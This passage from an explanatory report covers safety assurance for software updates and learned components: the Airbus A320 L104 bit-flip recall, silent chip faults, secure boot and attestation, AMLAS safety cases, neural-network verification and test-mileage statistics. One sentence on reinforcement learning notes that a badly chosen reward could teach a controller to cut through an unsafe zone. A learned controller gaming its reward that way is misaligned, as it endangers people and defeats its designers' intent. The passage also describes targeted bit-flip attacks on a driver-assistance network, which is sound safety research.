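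On 28 November, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) identified the vulnerability only in the ELAC B computer loaded with software standard L104. Earlier software on the same computer was unaffected, and so was all software on the newer ELAC E. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), requiring airlines to replace L104 with its predecessor, L103+, before the next flight. About 6,000 aircraft, or 60% of the A320-family aircraft in service, needed the change, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025).

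On most of these aircraft, mechanics loaded L103+ back onto the computers, for which Airbus allowed three hours of labour. About 1,000 of the oldest aircraft needed different computers. Most airlines coped overnight, but Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets until 8 December. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still grounded. In July 2026 EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) superseded the emergency directive. It keeps the ban on L104 but identifies the affected computers by part number. It permits L103+ as well as later ELACs that Airbus has cleared for installation.

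L104 was itself a safety improvement. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus had designed it to protect against loss of control in flight.

### How a program survives a flipped bit

Many airliner computers have error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits and uses them to repair a single flipped bit. This memory does not protect bits inside the processor, so designers add other defences. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), by Dewi Daniels, a software engineer who worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear, describes several. The main one is to have separate computers do the same calculation and outvote any that disagrees. The A380 team also kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its 0s and 1s swapped. If a particle strike corrupted one copy, the program could restore it from the other two. The swapped copy could also expose a fault that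 set all three to the same pattern, such as all zeros.

Suppose each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks. If the copies fail independently, the probability that two are corrupted is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or three in a trillion. Particle strikes, unlike a shared design fault, cause nearly independent failures, provided the copies are far enough apart that one particle cannot hit two.

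An update can undermine this protection by adding data that it doesn't cover. Suppose version 13 of the delivery drone's firmware adds a one-bit flag that allows the motors to stop after landing, and the programmer stores it once instead of three times. The old values are still protected, but a single flipped bit can now stop the motors in mid-air. Ordinary flight tests would almost certainly miss this because flips are rare, so testers have to cause them deliberately. The test rig in *FaultGene* (2026) connects real driving computers to a simulated road and flips bits in their processors. It can also delay sensor data or shift the assumed position of a sensor.

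Daniels suspects, though explicitly as a guess, that something similar happened with L104: the other channels did not cross-check a new function, and its critical data lacked enough protection. Just after the grounding, another safety specialist, Ladkin (2025), considered two possibilities in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*: either the L104 computers had more susceptible hardware, or the new code acted on a condition that a flipped bit could falsely create. The hardware explanation fits poorly with Airbus's instructions, which let mechanics fix many computers by reloading the software on the same hardware.

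EASA states that a software update introduced the susceptibility, and Airbus determined that going back to L103+ removes it. Neither has published which part of L104 was at fault. By January 2026, the US investigators had identified the software design only as a possible contributing factor, and their investigation was still open in May.

The origin of the particle is also uncertain. Airbus (2025) spoke of "intense solar radiation", but STCE points out that no solar proton storm was in progress on 30 October and thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. The difference matters to airlines because they could ground aircraft during a solar storm, but cosmic rays arrive all the time.

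The French notice adds that the pitch-down probably occurred as control switched from one ELAC to another. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers have since sued, alleging that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during such switches. No court or investigator has confirmed the allegation. A switch between ELACs would not rule out radiation, since a flipped bit could have caused it.

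A real solar storm occurred two weeks after the incident. Radiation experts estimated that at its peak it caused about 60 bit flips per hour in each gigabyte of aircraft memory. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would suffer a flip about every 17 hours, and a thousand such computers in the air would together suffer about one every minute. Airliners do not crash whenever there is a solar storm, so the usual defences evidently work well.

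Software also has to handle false but plausible data from faulty hardware. In 2008, a sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 produced brief false spikes in its angle-of-attack data. The flight-control software was designed to filter out such spikes, but two of them about 1.2 seconds apart got through, and the aircraft dived, injuring more than 100 people. According to STCE, the Australian investigators attributed the accident to the combination of the faulty unit and a limitation in the software's design.

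### Chips that miscalculate without an error message

Radiation can strike any chip, but some chips are defective from the factory or develop defects with age. A chip that crashes is easy to find and replace, but silent data corruption, in which a program finishes with a wrong answer and no sign of trouble, is much harder to catch.

Large data centres have the best figures on silent hardware faults because they run so many chips. At Google, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about one chip in 1,000 silently corrupts data. The share ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms, and these are lower bounds because tests miss some defective chips. Meta (2025) also reports about one silent fault per 1,000 devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that engineers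 used to worry about.

Mitra and colleagues also measured how often the known bad chips produce wrong outputs. The median rate was 820,000 per billion hours (820,000 FIT) for ordinary processors, or about one every 1,200 hours, and 916,000 FIT for the accelerators that run neural networks, or about one every 1,100 hours. If one ordinary processor in 1,000 is bad, the average over all of them is around 820 FIT, compared with the 10 FIT that ISO 26262 allows for the most dangerous hazards.

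This comparison is rough because data-centre chips differ from automotive chips, and most wrong outputs would not make a car do anything dangerous. Car makers also use safety processors with two cores that run the same instructions in lockstep and compare the results, which catches most such errors. But duplicating the large accelerators that run neural networks takes a lot of chip area and energy.

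Errors are also spread unevenly across machines, which the average does not show. In a fleet of 1,000 drones, 999 might never miscalculate while one does so every few weeks of flying. Testing a sample of the fleet would probably miss that drone, and testing every drone at the factory would not be enough either. In one Google server fleet, a few days of testing before use found only 12% of the defective machines. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors from a ByteDance cluster that trains language models. Many of the faults had developed with age. Standard tests missed more than 60% of defective devices because a chip might fail only on particular data. Error-correcting memory did not help because the errors arose in the chip's logic. The researchers instead reran the exact computation that had gone wrong, which is possible only after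 someone notices a problem.

The damage a flipped bit does in a neural network depends on which bit it is. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the least significant bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which has no noticeable effect on the network's output. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can dominate everything computed from it.

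Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, compared random and targeted bit flips in simulations of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They flipped two bits in the network's weights. When they chose the bits at random, the car came dangerously close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of runs, compared with none without a fault, and left its lane no more often than usual. When they instead searched for the most harmful bits and flipped them at the most dangerous moment, the car came dangerously close in up to 42% of runs and left its lane in up to 76%.

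Neither result measures how often accidents would happen. The network has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, so random faults would almost never hit the worst ones, though an attacker able to alter memory could target them. Standard error-correcting memory can detect two flipped bits in the same word but cannot repair them, so a car designed to stop safely when it detects such an error would have some protection. Real faults may also differ from the ones testers inject. In more than three million hours of simulator time on a graphics processor's circuits, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that most bit-flip errors involved more than one bit.

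Hardware errors can also enter a learned component before it reaches a vehicle. During training, many processors calculate how each weight should change and pool their results. Meta describes how one faulty processor can contribute wrong values that the others then use, while training appears to continue normally. If the errors remain in the finished weights, every drone that receives them has the same flaw, so a random hardware failure in a data centre becomes a systematic failure in the fleet. Software checks during training catch some of these errors. In *TrainSDC* (2026), they detected 71% of the faults injected while training one small language model and 63% for another, with one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. They detected only about 40% of the faults that corrupted just ten numbers.

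### What the camera and the computer allow

Even a perfect chip can only process the data its sensors capture. Suppose the drone's camera has a 90-degree field of view and is 1,920 pixels wide. Near the centre of the image, an object w metres wide at a distance of d metres appears 960 × w/d pixels wide. A washing line 5 mm thick appears about one pixel wide at five metres and a quarter of a pixel wide at 20 metres.

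A drone flying at 12 metres per second that takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs

12 × 0.2 + 12²/(2 × 4) = 20.4 metres

to stop. It therefore has to detect the line while it covers only a quarter of a pixel. Against a dull wall this may be possible, because the network can combine faint traces from many pixels along the line. Against a bright sky every pixel may already be at its maximum value, with or without the line. The two scenes then produce exactly the same image, and any program that works from that image alone must respond to both in the same way. No update can recover the line.

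An update can still make the drone safer by relying less on that image. Version 13 could compare earlier frames taken from other angles, use a map of known wires, or slow down. At 5 metres per second the drone stops in just over four metres, and at that distance the line is more than a pixel wide. To keep flying at 12 metres per second, the drone needs a better camera or another kind of sensor.

The drone's onboard computer also limits what its software can do. A larger network may recognise more washing lines but take longer to do so on the same chip. If the reaction time rises from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, the drone travels another 1.2 metres before it brakes, which is a large part of the three metres it must keep from people. A test on a fast office computer would show the improved recognition but not the added delay.

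The same network can give different answers on different chips. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A neural network adds up a great many products, and different chips, or different versions of the software that translates the network for a chip, split these sums up differently. The differences are usually tiny, but if a drone brakes when its confidence that it sees a wire reaches 0.5, a value of 0.4999999 on one chip and 0.5000001 on another produce opposite decisions.

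Lower numerical precision causes larger differences. To save time and power, makers often convert a network's weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. If the weights run from −1 to 1 and the integers from −127 to 127, each step is about 0.008, so a weight of 0.003 rounds to zero. Average accuracy may hardly change while the answers on rare objects, such as thin wires, get worse. Test results therefore apply to the tested combination of weights, chip and precision. If the maker changes the chip but keeps version 13, it should at least rerun the tests in which small differences could change a decision.

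### Proving which software is running

All of this evidence is useless if the drone is running different software from the version that was assessed. On the A320s, mechanics read the part number from each computer before and after loading L103+. This works when everyone is honest and careful, but altered software can display the correct part number. The legal identification numbers that some road-vehicle rules attach to approved software have the same weakness.

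A cryptographic hash, like the one Gubrud and Altmann proposed for weapons records, identifies a file by its content. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one weight in version 13 would change about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

A hash does not show who made the file, so the maker also signs it. In code signing, the maker computes the hash of version 13 and uses a secret private key to produce a signature for that hash. The drone holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. When the update arrives, the drone computes the file's hash, checks the signature against it and refuses to install the file if they do not match.

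An attacker could get round this by replacing the program that does the checking. Secure boot prevents this by starting from something that no update can change. When the drone is switched on:

1. The processor runs a small program fixed in the chip at manufacture.
2. This program checks the next one, the bootloader, against a public key whose hash the maker has burned permanently into the chip.
3. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way.
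4. The operating system checks the flight software and the network's weights before running them.

Each program checks the next one in the chain. If a check fails, the drone stops or starts a recovery version. No earlier program checks the first one, so if all the software were replaceable, the chain would have nothing trustworthy at its start.

An old software version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Designers therefore often add a counter in the chip that can only go up, and the drone rejects any version with a lower number. This rule causes difficulty when the safe course is to return to an older version, as it was with the A320. A drone maker in that position would have to re-sign the old software under a new, higher number, and should prepare for this before an emergency.

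Secure boot protects the drone, but a regulator or an arms inspector also needs proof from outside. Remote attestation provides it with a protected chip, or a protected part of the main processor, that holds a secret key and a running record of what has started. Before each program runs, the one before it computes its hash and sends it to the protected chip, which updates its record R:

new R = hash(old R, hash of the program).

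Each value depends on the one before, so changing a program or the order in which programs start changes R, and software cannot set R to a value of its choice. To check the drone, the inspector sends a fresh random number, which stops the drone from replaying an old answer. The protected chip signs this number together with R and sends back the result. The inspector checks the signature and compares R with the value that version 13 should produce. The secret key has to stay in hardware because an altered program that could read it could sign a false report.

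Cars have dozens of computers, often from different suppliers, and an attacker who controlled the update server could reach all of them at once. Uptane, an open framework for updating car software, therefore divides control of updates between two servers. The image repository lists all approved software, signed with keys that the maker keeps offline. The director repository decides which software each car should get, and signs its instructions with online keys because it has to respond to individual cars.

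To begin an update, each of the car's computers signs a report of its installed software, and a main computer sends the reports to the director. The director replies with signed instructions for that car. The main computer then collects the matching records from the image repository and checks the signatures, expiry dates and version numbers on both. It accepts an update only if both servers give the same hash and length for the file and the file suits the hardware it is meant for. After installation, the computers send new reports.

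An attacker who takes over Uptane's director can choose among approved files but cannot add a malicious one, because the offline keys are out of reach. This protection is weaker for small computers that check only the director's signature, which Uptane allows when they lack the computing power to check more. Uptane protects only the delivery of updates, so the car still needs secure boot to check the software each time it starts, and its computers need somewhere safe to keep their keys.

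Attestation proves which software a machine loaded, but not that the software behaves safely. L104 was genuine Airbus software, correctly installed, so every check described here would have accepted it, as well as the Waymo release that introduced the school-bus defect. The usual form of attestation also records only what was loaded at start-up, so it would not reveal a bit that flipped in memory an hour later, and it cannot detect a misaligned camera. With a matching report, a regulator can be confident that a drone started up with the version 13 described in the safety case, but has no new evidence about whether version 13 will avoid a washing line.

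## Learned control behaviour and the missing specification

Engineers get much of their evidence about how conventional software behaves by comparing it with a written specification. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so it has no detailed specification. Engineers have developed substitutes, including mathematical proofs about the trained network and safety cases built around its training data, but these replace only part of what a specification provides.

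### Requirements, traceability and coverage

Suppose the drone must brake if it is airborne and there is a person or a wire ahead. An engineer writes this down as a numbered requirement, and a programmer turns it into code:

```
if airborne and (person or wire):
    brake()
update_position()
```

Traceability means that every requirement links to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code links back to a requirement. Missing links then reveal untested requirements and code that nobody asked for. The calculation that brought down the first Ariane 5, for example, served no purpose on that rocket after lift-off.

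Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Under DO-178C, engineers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure the coverage. If the tests leave some code unexercised, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code is superfluous. Statement coverage means that every line has run, and decision coverage adds that every decision has come out both true and false. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must then also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests achieve this for the code above:

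| Test | Airborne | Person | Wire | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the drone is airborne, tests 1 and 3 only in the person, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wire, and the outcome changes within each pair.

Suppose the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", so that the drone brakes only for a person and a wire together. One test in flight with both present runs every line, and another on the ground with neither makes the decision false. The faulty program passes both tests, with full statement and decision coverage, but fails test 1, where there is a person but no wire. Even with full MC/DC coverage, a program can still fly into a dog if nobody wrote a requirement about dogs.

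### What changes when the behaviour is learned

In the code above, "person" is either true or false. On the real drone, a neural network has to infer this from a camera image. The requirement "detect people" is easy to write, but nobody can turn it into rules about pixels that cover someone crouching, carrying a mattress or half hidden behind a hedge. Developers therefore collect images, label them, and train the network until its outputs match the labels. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing detailed software specifications with representative data sets.

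Developers have n pairs of images and labels, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and assume that an unknown function f produced the labels. Training searches for a function h that approximates f. If someone had written f down, a tester could compare h with it on any image, but the developers know its value only for the n images they labelled. If none of these shows a person in a wheelchair, a reviewer has no written specification in which to find the omission, and test images from the same collection will have the same gap.

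Traceability also becomes much weaker. Every weight in the network may contribute to every detection, so no one can identify the weights that implement the requirement about people. Engineers can instead trace the requirement to the training data, for example by counting the images of people in wheelchairs. This shows that the network was trained on such images, but not that it learned to recognise people in wheelchairs.

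Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, because one photograph of an empty field can run every line of the code. That code consists mostly of loops that multiply, add and apply a simple function to the result, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Testers could instead treat each ReLU as a decision and require both outcomes, but a few images might achieve that too, and the network's behaviour depends on which ReLUs are active together. A small network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these can never occur, but far too many remain to test.

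The older methods still work for the ordinary code that resizes the image, loads the network's weights and acts on its output. A mistake in that code can be as dangerous as a bad detection.

A fixed version of a neural network, run on the same chip, gives the same output for the same image every time, apart from small rounding differences. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a web page about the AI working group of a European aviation standards body, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for a fixed version. The difficulty is that nobody can predict the network's output for a new image by reading its weights.

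### Building a safety case around the data

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York propose a six-stage method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each stage produces evidence and a section of the safety case that explains what the evidence supports. They illustrate the method with a camera-based stop sign detector in a self-driving car.

In Stage 1, engineers set the scope by describing the car, the roads it will use and the detector's job. They then work out what the detector must achieve for the car to be safe. The evidence from this stage is the descriptions and the safety requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Its chance of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1% per frame. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

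The significance of these figures depends on how the rest of the car uses the detections. At ten frames per second, a 1% error rate allows 360 false detections an hour, so the car cannot brake for each one. If it waits for three in a row, and errors in successive frames are independent, it will stop for no reason about once every 28 hours. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may fool the detector in every frame, so the errors will not be independent. The 95% figure has a similar weakness if engineers calculate it over all frames together. A detector could meet it by detecting 95 out of 100 signs in every frame and never detecting the other five.

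In stage 2, engineers translate the safety requirements into measures that developers can use in training and testing. The evidence is the list of translated requirements, with reviews or simulations to show that they preserve the original meaning. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position, and sets a minimum of 0.90. Paterson and colleagues add that engineers must show that a detector meeting this threshold also satisfies the three safety requirements. This matters because a detector that finds 90% of signs and never raises a false alarm can score 0.90 while missing twice as many signs as the first requirement allows.

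The detector must also keep its score in rain, fog, glare and different light levels, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. The example divides these six features into three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations. Even 100 images of each would total 172,800, and some combinations, such as heavy fog with strong glare, may be very hard to find.

In stage 3, which covers the data, the developers must show that the images are relevant to the car's roads and camera, complete enough to cover the expected conditions, accurately labelled, and balanced so that rare but important cases appear often enough. They divide the images into development data for training, internal test data and verification data. The evidence consists of the data requirements, a log of how the developers obtained the images, and the results of checks on the images. Photographs of American signs taken in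 sunshine might not be relevant enough for a car in Scotland, even if every label were correct.

The evidence for Stage 4, training, is a record of the type of network, the training settings, the reasons for choosing them, and the results on the internal test data. Stage 5 then tests the chosen network on the verification data. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* likewise calls for test data that does not overlap with the training data, because a network can do well on images it has effectively memorised. The separation can also fail gradually if developers see the verification results, adjust the network and test again many times, because they are then in effect training on the verification data.

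In stage 6, engineers install the network in the car and check that the original safety requirements still hold. Their evidence comes from tests of the complete system and a record of the errors that the rest of the car must tolerate. They might discover that the car's camera sits lower than the one that took the training images. A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. A failure in fog might lead to a new requirement, more training images taken in fog, and retraining.

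AMLAS requires developers to write down assumptions that a single accuracy score would hide, but it cannot show whether their list of conditions is complete. It is designed mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) also criticises it for relying on manual work and for not fully addressing systems that keep learning in use.

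Learned control is harder to specify than learned detection because several steering angles may be safe at the same moment, whereas an image either contains a stop sign or does not. In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions and learns to increase a numerical reward, so the reward partly replaces the specification. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to this kind of training. In its example, a vehicle must reach a goal, minimise time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. A badly chosen reward might teach the network to take a short cut through an unsafe zone.

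Some newer driving networks also take instructions in ordinary language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) argues that existing approaches to driving safety cases do not suit these vision-language-action models, because those approaches overlook hazards from users' instructions. A passenger might tell the car to follow a van that is about to run a red light, and a safety case about detecting signs would not specify what the car should do.

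### Proving what a network can do

Tests check individual inputs. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input in a given range, or finds an input that breaks it, called a counterexample. Suppose a very small network sets the drone's speed in metres per second from two sensor values, x₁ and x₂, that both lie between 0 and 1:

y = 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

The maker wants proof that the speed y never exceeds 2.5. Since x₁ is at most 1, the first term is at most 2. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so subtracting the second term cannot increase the total. The speed therefore never exceeds 2, so the property holds for all infinitely many possible inputs.

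Suppose retraining changes the first weight from 2 to 2.6. The input (1, 0) then gives a speed of 2.6, which breaks the property. Only about one in 520 inputs chosen uniformly at random from the permitted range gives a speed above 2.5, so 100 random tests would miss the problem about 82% of the time. The old proof does not cover the new weights, although engineers can sometimes reuse parts of it.

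In larger networks, simple bounds like these soon become too loose. For example, suppose we want to prove that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each term can reach 1, so adding their limits shows only that y ≤ 2. But the two terms can't both be positive, so we can prove the property by splitting the problem into two cases. If x ≥ 0, the second term is zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If x < 0, the first term is zero and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

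In this method, called branch and bound, the tool calculates bounds, splits the cases that the bounds cannot settle, and repeats. In the worst case the number of cases doubles with every ReLU, so good tools rely on bounds tight enough to settle most cases without splitting them.

An early success came in 2017 with ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Researchers had built a prototype that replaced its very large table of advice with 45 small neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft and chooses one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn. Guy Katz and colleagues wrote a program called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

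The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds per combination, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Not every counterexample indicates a collision risk, because one property concerns only how the networks rank their advice when the other aircraft is far away.

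ACAS Xu suits formal verification because it effectively had a specification. The table already contained the intended advice, and engineers could state properties in terms of distances, angles and speeds. A camera image doesn't provide these quantities directly. Most proofs about image networks therefore address the narrower question of whether the answer stays the same when every pixel of a particular image changes by a small amount.

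The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The results varied widely with the type of network:

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Stability of a learned drone controller | 80 | 68 | 12 |
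| Image classifier with 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The YOLO benchmark in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* shows how far neural network verification has progressed. YOLO is a widely used family of object detectors, but the benchmark replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one and uses images of only 52 by 52 pixels. A high-definition frame has over 700 times as many pixels. The benchmark was still in the extended track, for problems that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include in the main track.

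In 36 of the 45 traffic-sign problems, α,β-CROWN found a change to the image that broke the property, and it could not prove the property in the other nine. The problems allowed each pixel to change by between 1 and 15 levels of brightness. Two of the three networks had recognised more than 95% of German signs correctly in ordinary tests, so a network can have high average accuracy and still make errors on images very close to those it gets right. Such changes may never occur by chance on a road, so the result does not mean that the networks would misread most signs.

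Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of a standard set of small images correctly, but its developers could prove for only 66% of the images that a change of 2/255 in every pixel would not alter the answer. A network of the same design, trained for a change of 8/255, classified 57% of the images correctly and was proven to withstand that change on 35%.

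The benchmark for a learned drone controller is closer to the task of flying. It tests whether the controller always brings the drone back towards a stable state. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. If its value always falls, the drone must settle down. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems. However, a second small neural network approximates the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation, not directly to a real drone in wind.

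Researchers use a similar method to handle camera images. In a benchmark about an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, they place an image-generating network in front of the controller. The network's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Researchers can then state a property in physical terms, such as how much the controller may steer at a given distance from the line. Several tools settled all 60 problems in the benchmark. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they do not cover a puddle or a parked truck that it never generates.

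The verification tools can be wrong too. NeuralSAT returned 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN returned one. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes it, but a false proof is much harder to detect. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs will probably be needed more as verification tools become easier to write. The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, built it in two months with an AI coding tool, and it settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error.

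Rounding is another source of doubt, because many tools analyse a network as if it used exact numbers, while the drone's chip rounds them. Rounding would not matter for the small network above, which has a margin of 0.5 between its highest speed and the limit, but it might if the margin were 0.0000001.

### One network for the whole drive

Driving software has traditionally consisted of modules. One detects objects, another predicts their movements, a third plans a path, and a fourth turns the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end system instead uses a single network trained to go from sensor data to driving. According to Chen and colleagues, the British company Wayve's AV2.0 system works this way.

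Engineers can test modules separately, for example by running a pedestrian detector on a million stored images and comparing each output with a label. For an end-to-end network, the same recordings show what a human driver did, but a different steering angle is not necessarily a mistake. After the network steers differently, the camera would also record different images, so testing the network properly requires a simulator that can generate those images, or driving on a real road.

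Chen and colleagues, who include a safety engineer from Wayve, set out how to build an assurance case for AV2.0. They replace the main claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with the more concrete claim that it meets all its requirements, and add a supporting claim that the requirements are complete and correct. They then divide the case into 15 steps across three phases: writing the requirements, verification and validation, and operation after release. For each step they ask about the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and how well each has been checked. The full case would have at least 150 parts. It also records "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false.

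The three published sample parts contain little evidence about driving. The first relies on requirements documents, reviews of them and a score for the training and test data. The second is an argument that suitable people carry out the tests, supported by their CVs and checks of their qualifications. The third covers monitoring and updates after release, and relies on audit reports and descriptions of the methods. A car could still drive badly even if all this evidence were in order. The samples illustrate a framework and are not Wayve's complete safety case, so Wayve may have better evidence. Chen and colleagues call the current measures qualitative and insufficient to support arguments that rest on complex evidence.

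This framework does not depend on looking inside the network. Whether that is acceptable is disputed, and both sides can cite a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or another object. Each change discarded the history of her movement, so the software failed to predict her path across the road.

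Those who want an inspectable structure emphasise that investigators could find this out. The modules had recorded what they detected and predicted, so engineers knew what to repair. Waymo could likewise trace its collision with a utility pole to a low damage score. With one large network, developers might know only that the car did not brake. They could retrain it on similar scenes, but would struggle to show that they had removed the cause and not just improved its response to those examples. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy also notes that a lack of explainability can make learned models hard to analyse.

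Supporters of end-to-end networks cite the same crash, because the boundaries between modules helped to cause it. A list of labelled objects leaves out much of what the camera captured, and a network trained as a whole can use that information without first classifying an object as a bicycle. Modular cars are also less transparent than they look, since their detectors are usually neural networks that nobody can interpret either. On this view, assessors should judge a car by how it behaves across a wide range of situations, much as a driving examiner judges a person.

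The comparison with a driving test is weak, because an examiner can assume that a human candidate has ordinary human abilities, such as recognising a person in an unusual costume, but nobody can assume this of a network. Inspectable modules mainly make a system easier to test and its faults easier to locate, which is most valuable for rare dangers, where tests of the whole vehicle provide little evidence. But they do not provide a failure rate for the whole car, and good modules can still work badly together.

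As a compromise, some developers train an end-to-end network to produce extra outputs, such as a map of nearby objects or a sentence explaining its decision. These can help engineers find mistakes, but a correct output does not prove that the network used the same information to drive. The map might show a pedestrian and the car might still fail to brake. To test the connection, engineers would have to alter the internal signals that produce the output and check whether the driving also changes.

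### Standards for learned components

Road vehicles already have ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, which extends the development process of ISO 26262 to AI. Chen and colleagues describe it as covering hazards specific to AI, the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring in use. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster and with less agreement than a full international standard. Following ISO/PAS 8800 is not in itself a legal requirement.

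Aviation has taken longer. In 2019, EUROCAE and the American body SAE International set up a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning in aircraft, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. A public consultation on the draft opened on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee has so far published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, neither of which explains how a manufacturer can get a learned component approved.

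In November 2025, EASA opened its first formal regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, for public comment. It has no legal force until the authorities adopt a final text. Without an accepted standard, a manufacturer that wants to use a neural network in a safety-critical aircraft function has to agree with the regulator, project by project, on what evidence will replace traceability and structural coverage.

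## What test mileage proves, and what a new version does to the count

Engineers have no detailed specification to check a learned component against, so many instead run the machine for a long time and count the failures. This method doesn't require looking inside the software, so it works the same way for a neural network as for hand-written code. The length of the run depends on how rare the failures must be, and every update raises the question of whether the count has to start again.

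### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose the maker of the delivery drone wants to show that version 12 fails dangerously on fewer than one flight in 100,000. Let p be the chance of a dangerous failure on each flight. If flights are independent and p never changes, the chance that n flights in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker wants a run so long that a drone exactly at the limit would complete it only 5% of the time:

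(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. The maker therefore needs

n ≈ 3/p

flights without a failure, which is 300,000 here. A fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day would take 300 days. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. If one flight fails, the maker can carry on and reach the same 95% confidence after 4.7/p flights, but only by continuing to fly the software that has just failed.

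The 5% is the chance that a drone at the limit would pass the test by luck. It is not the chance that version 12 misses the target, which also depends on what the maker knew about that version before the first flight.

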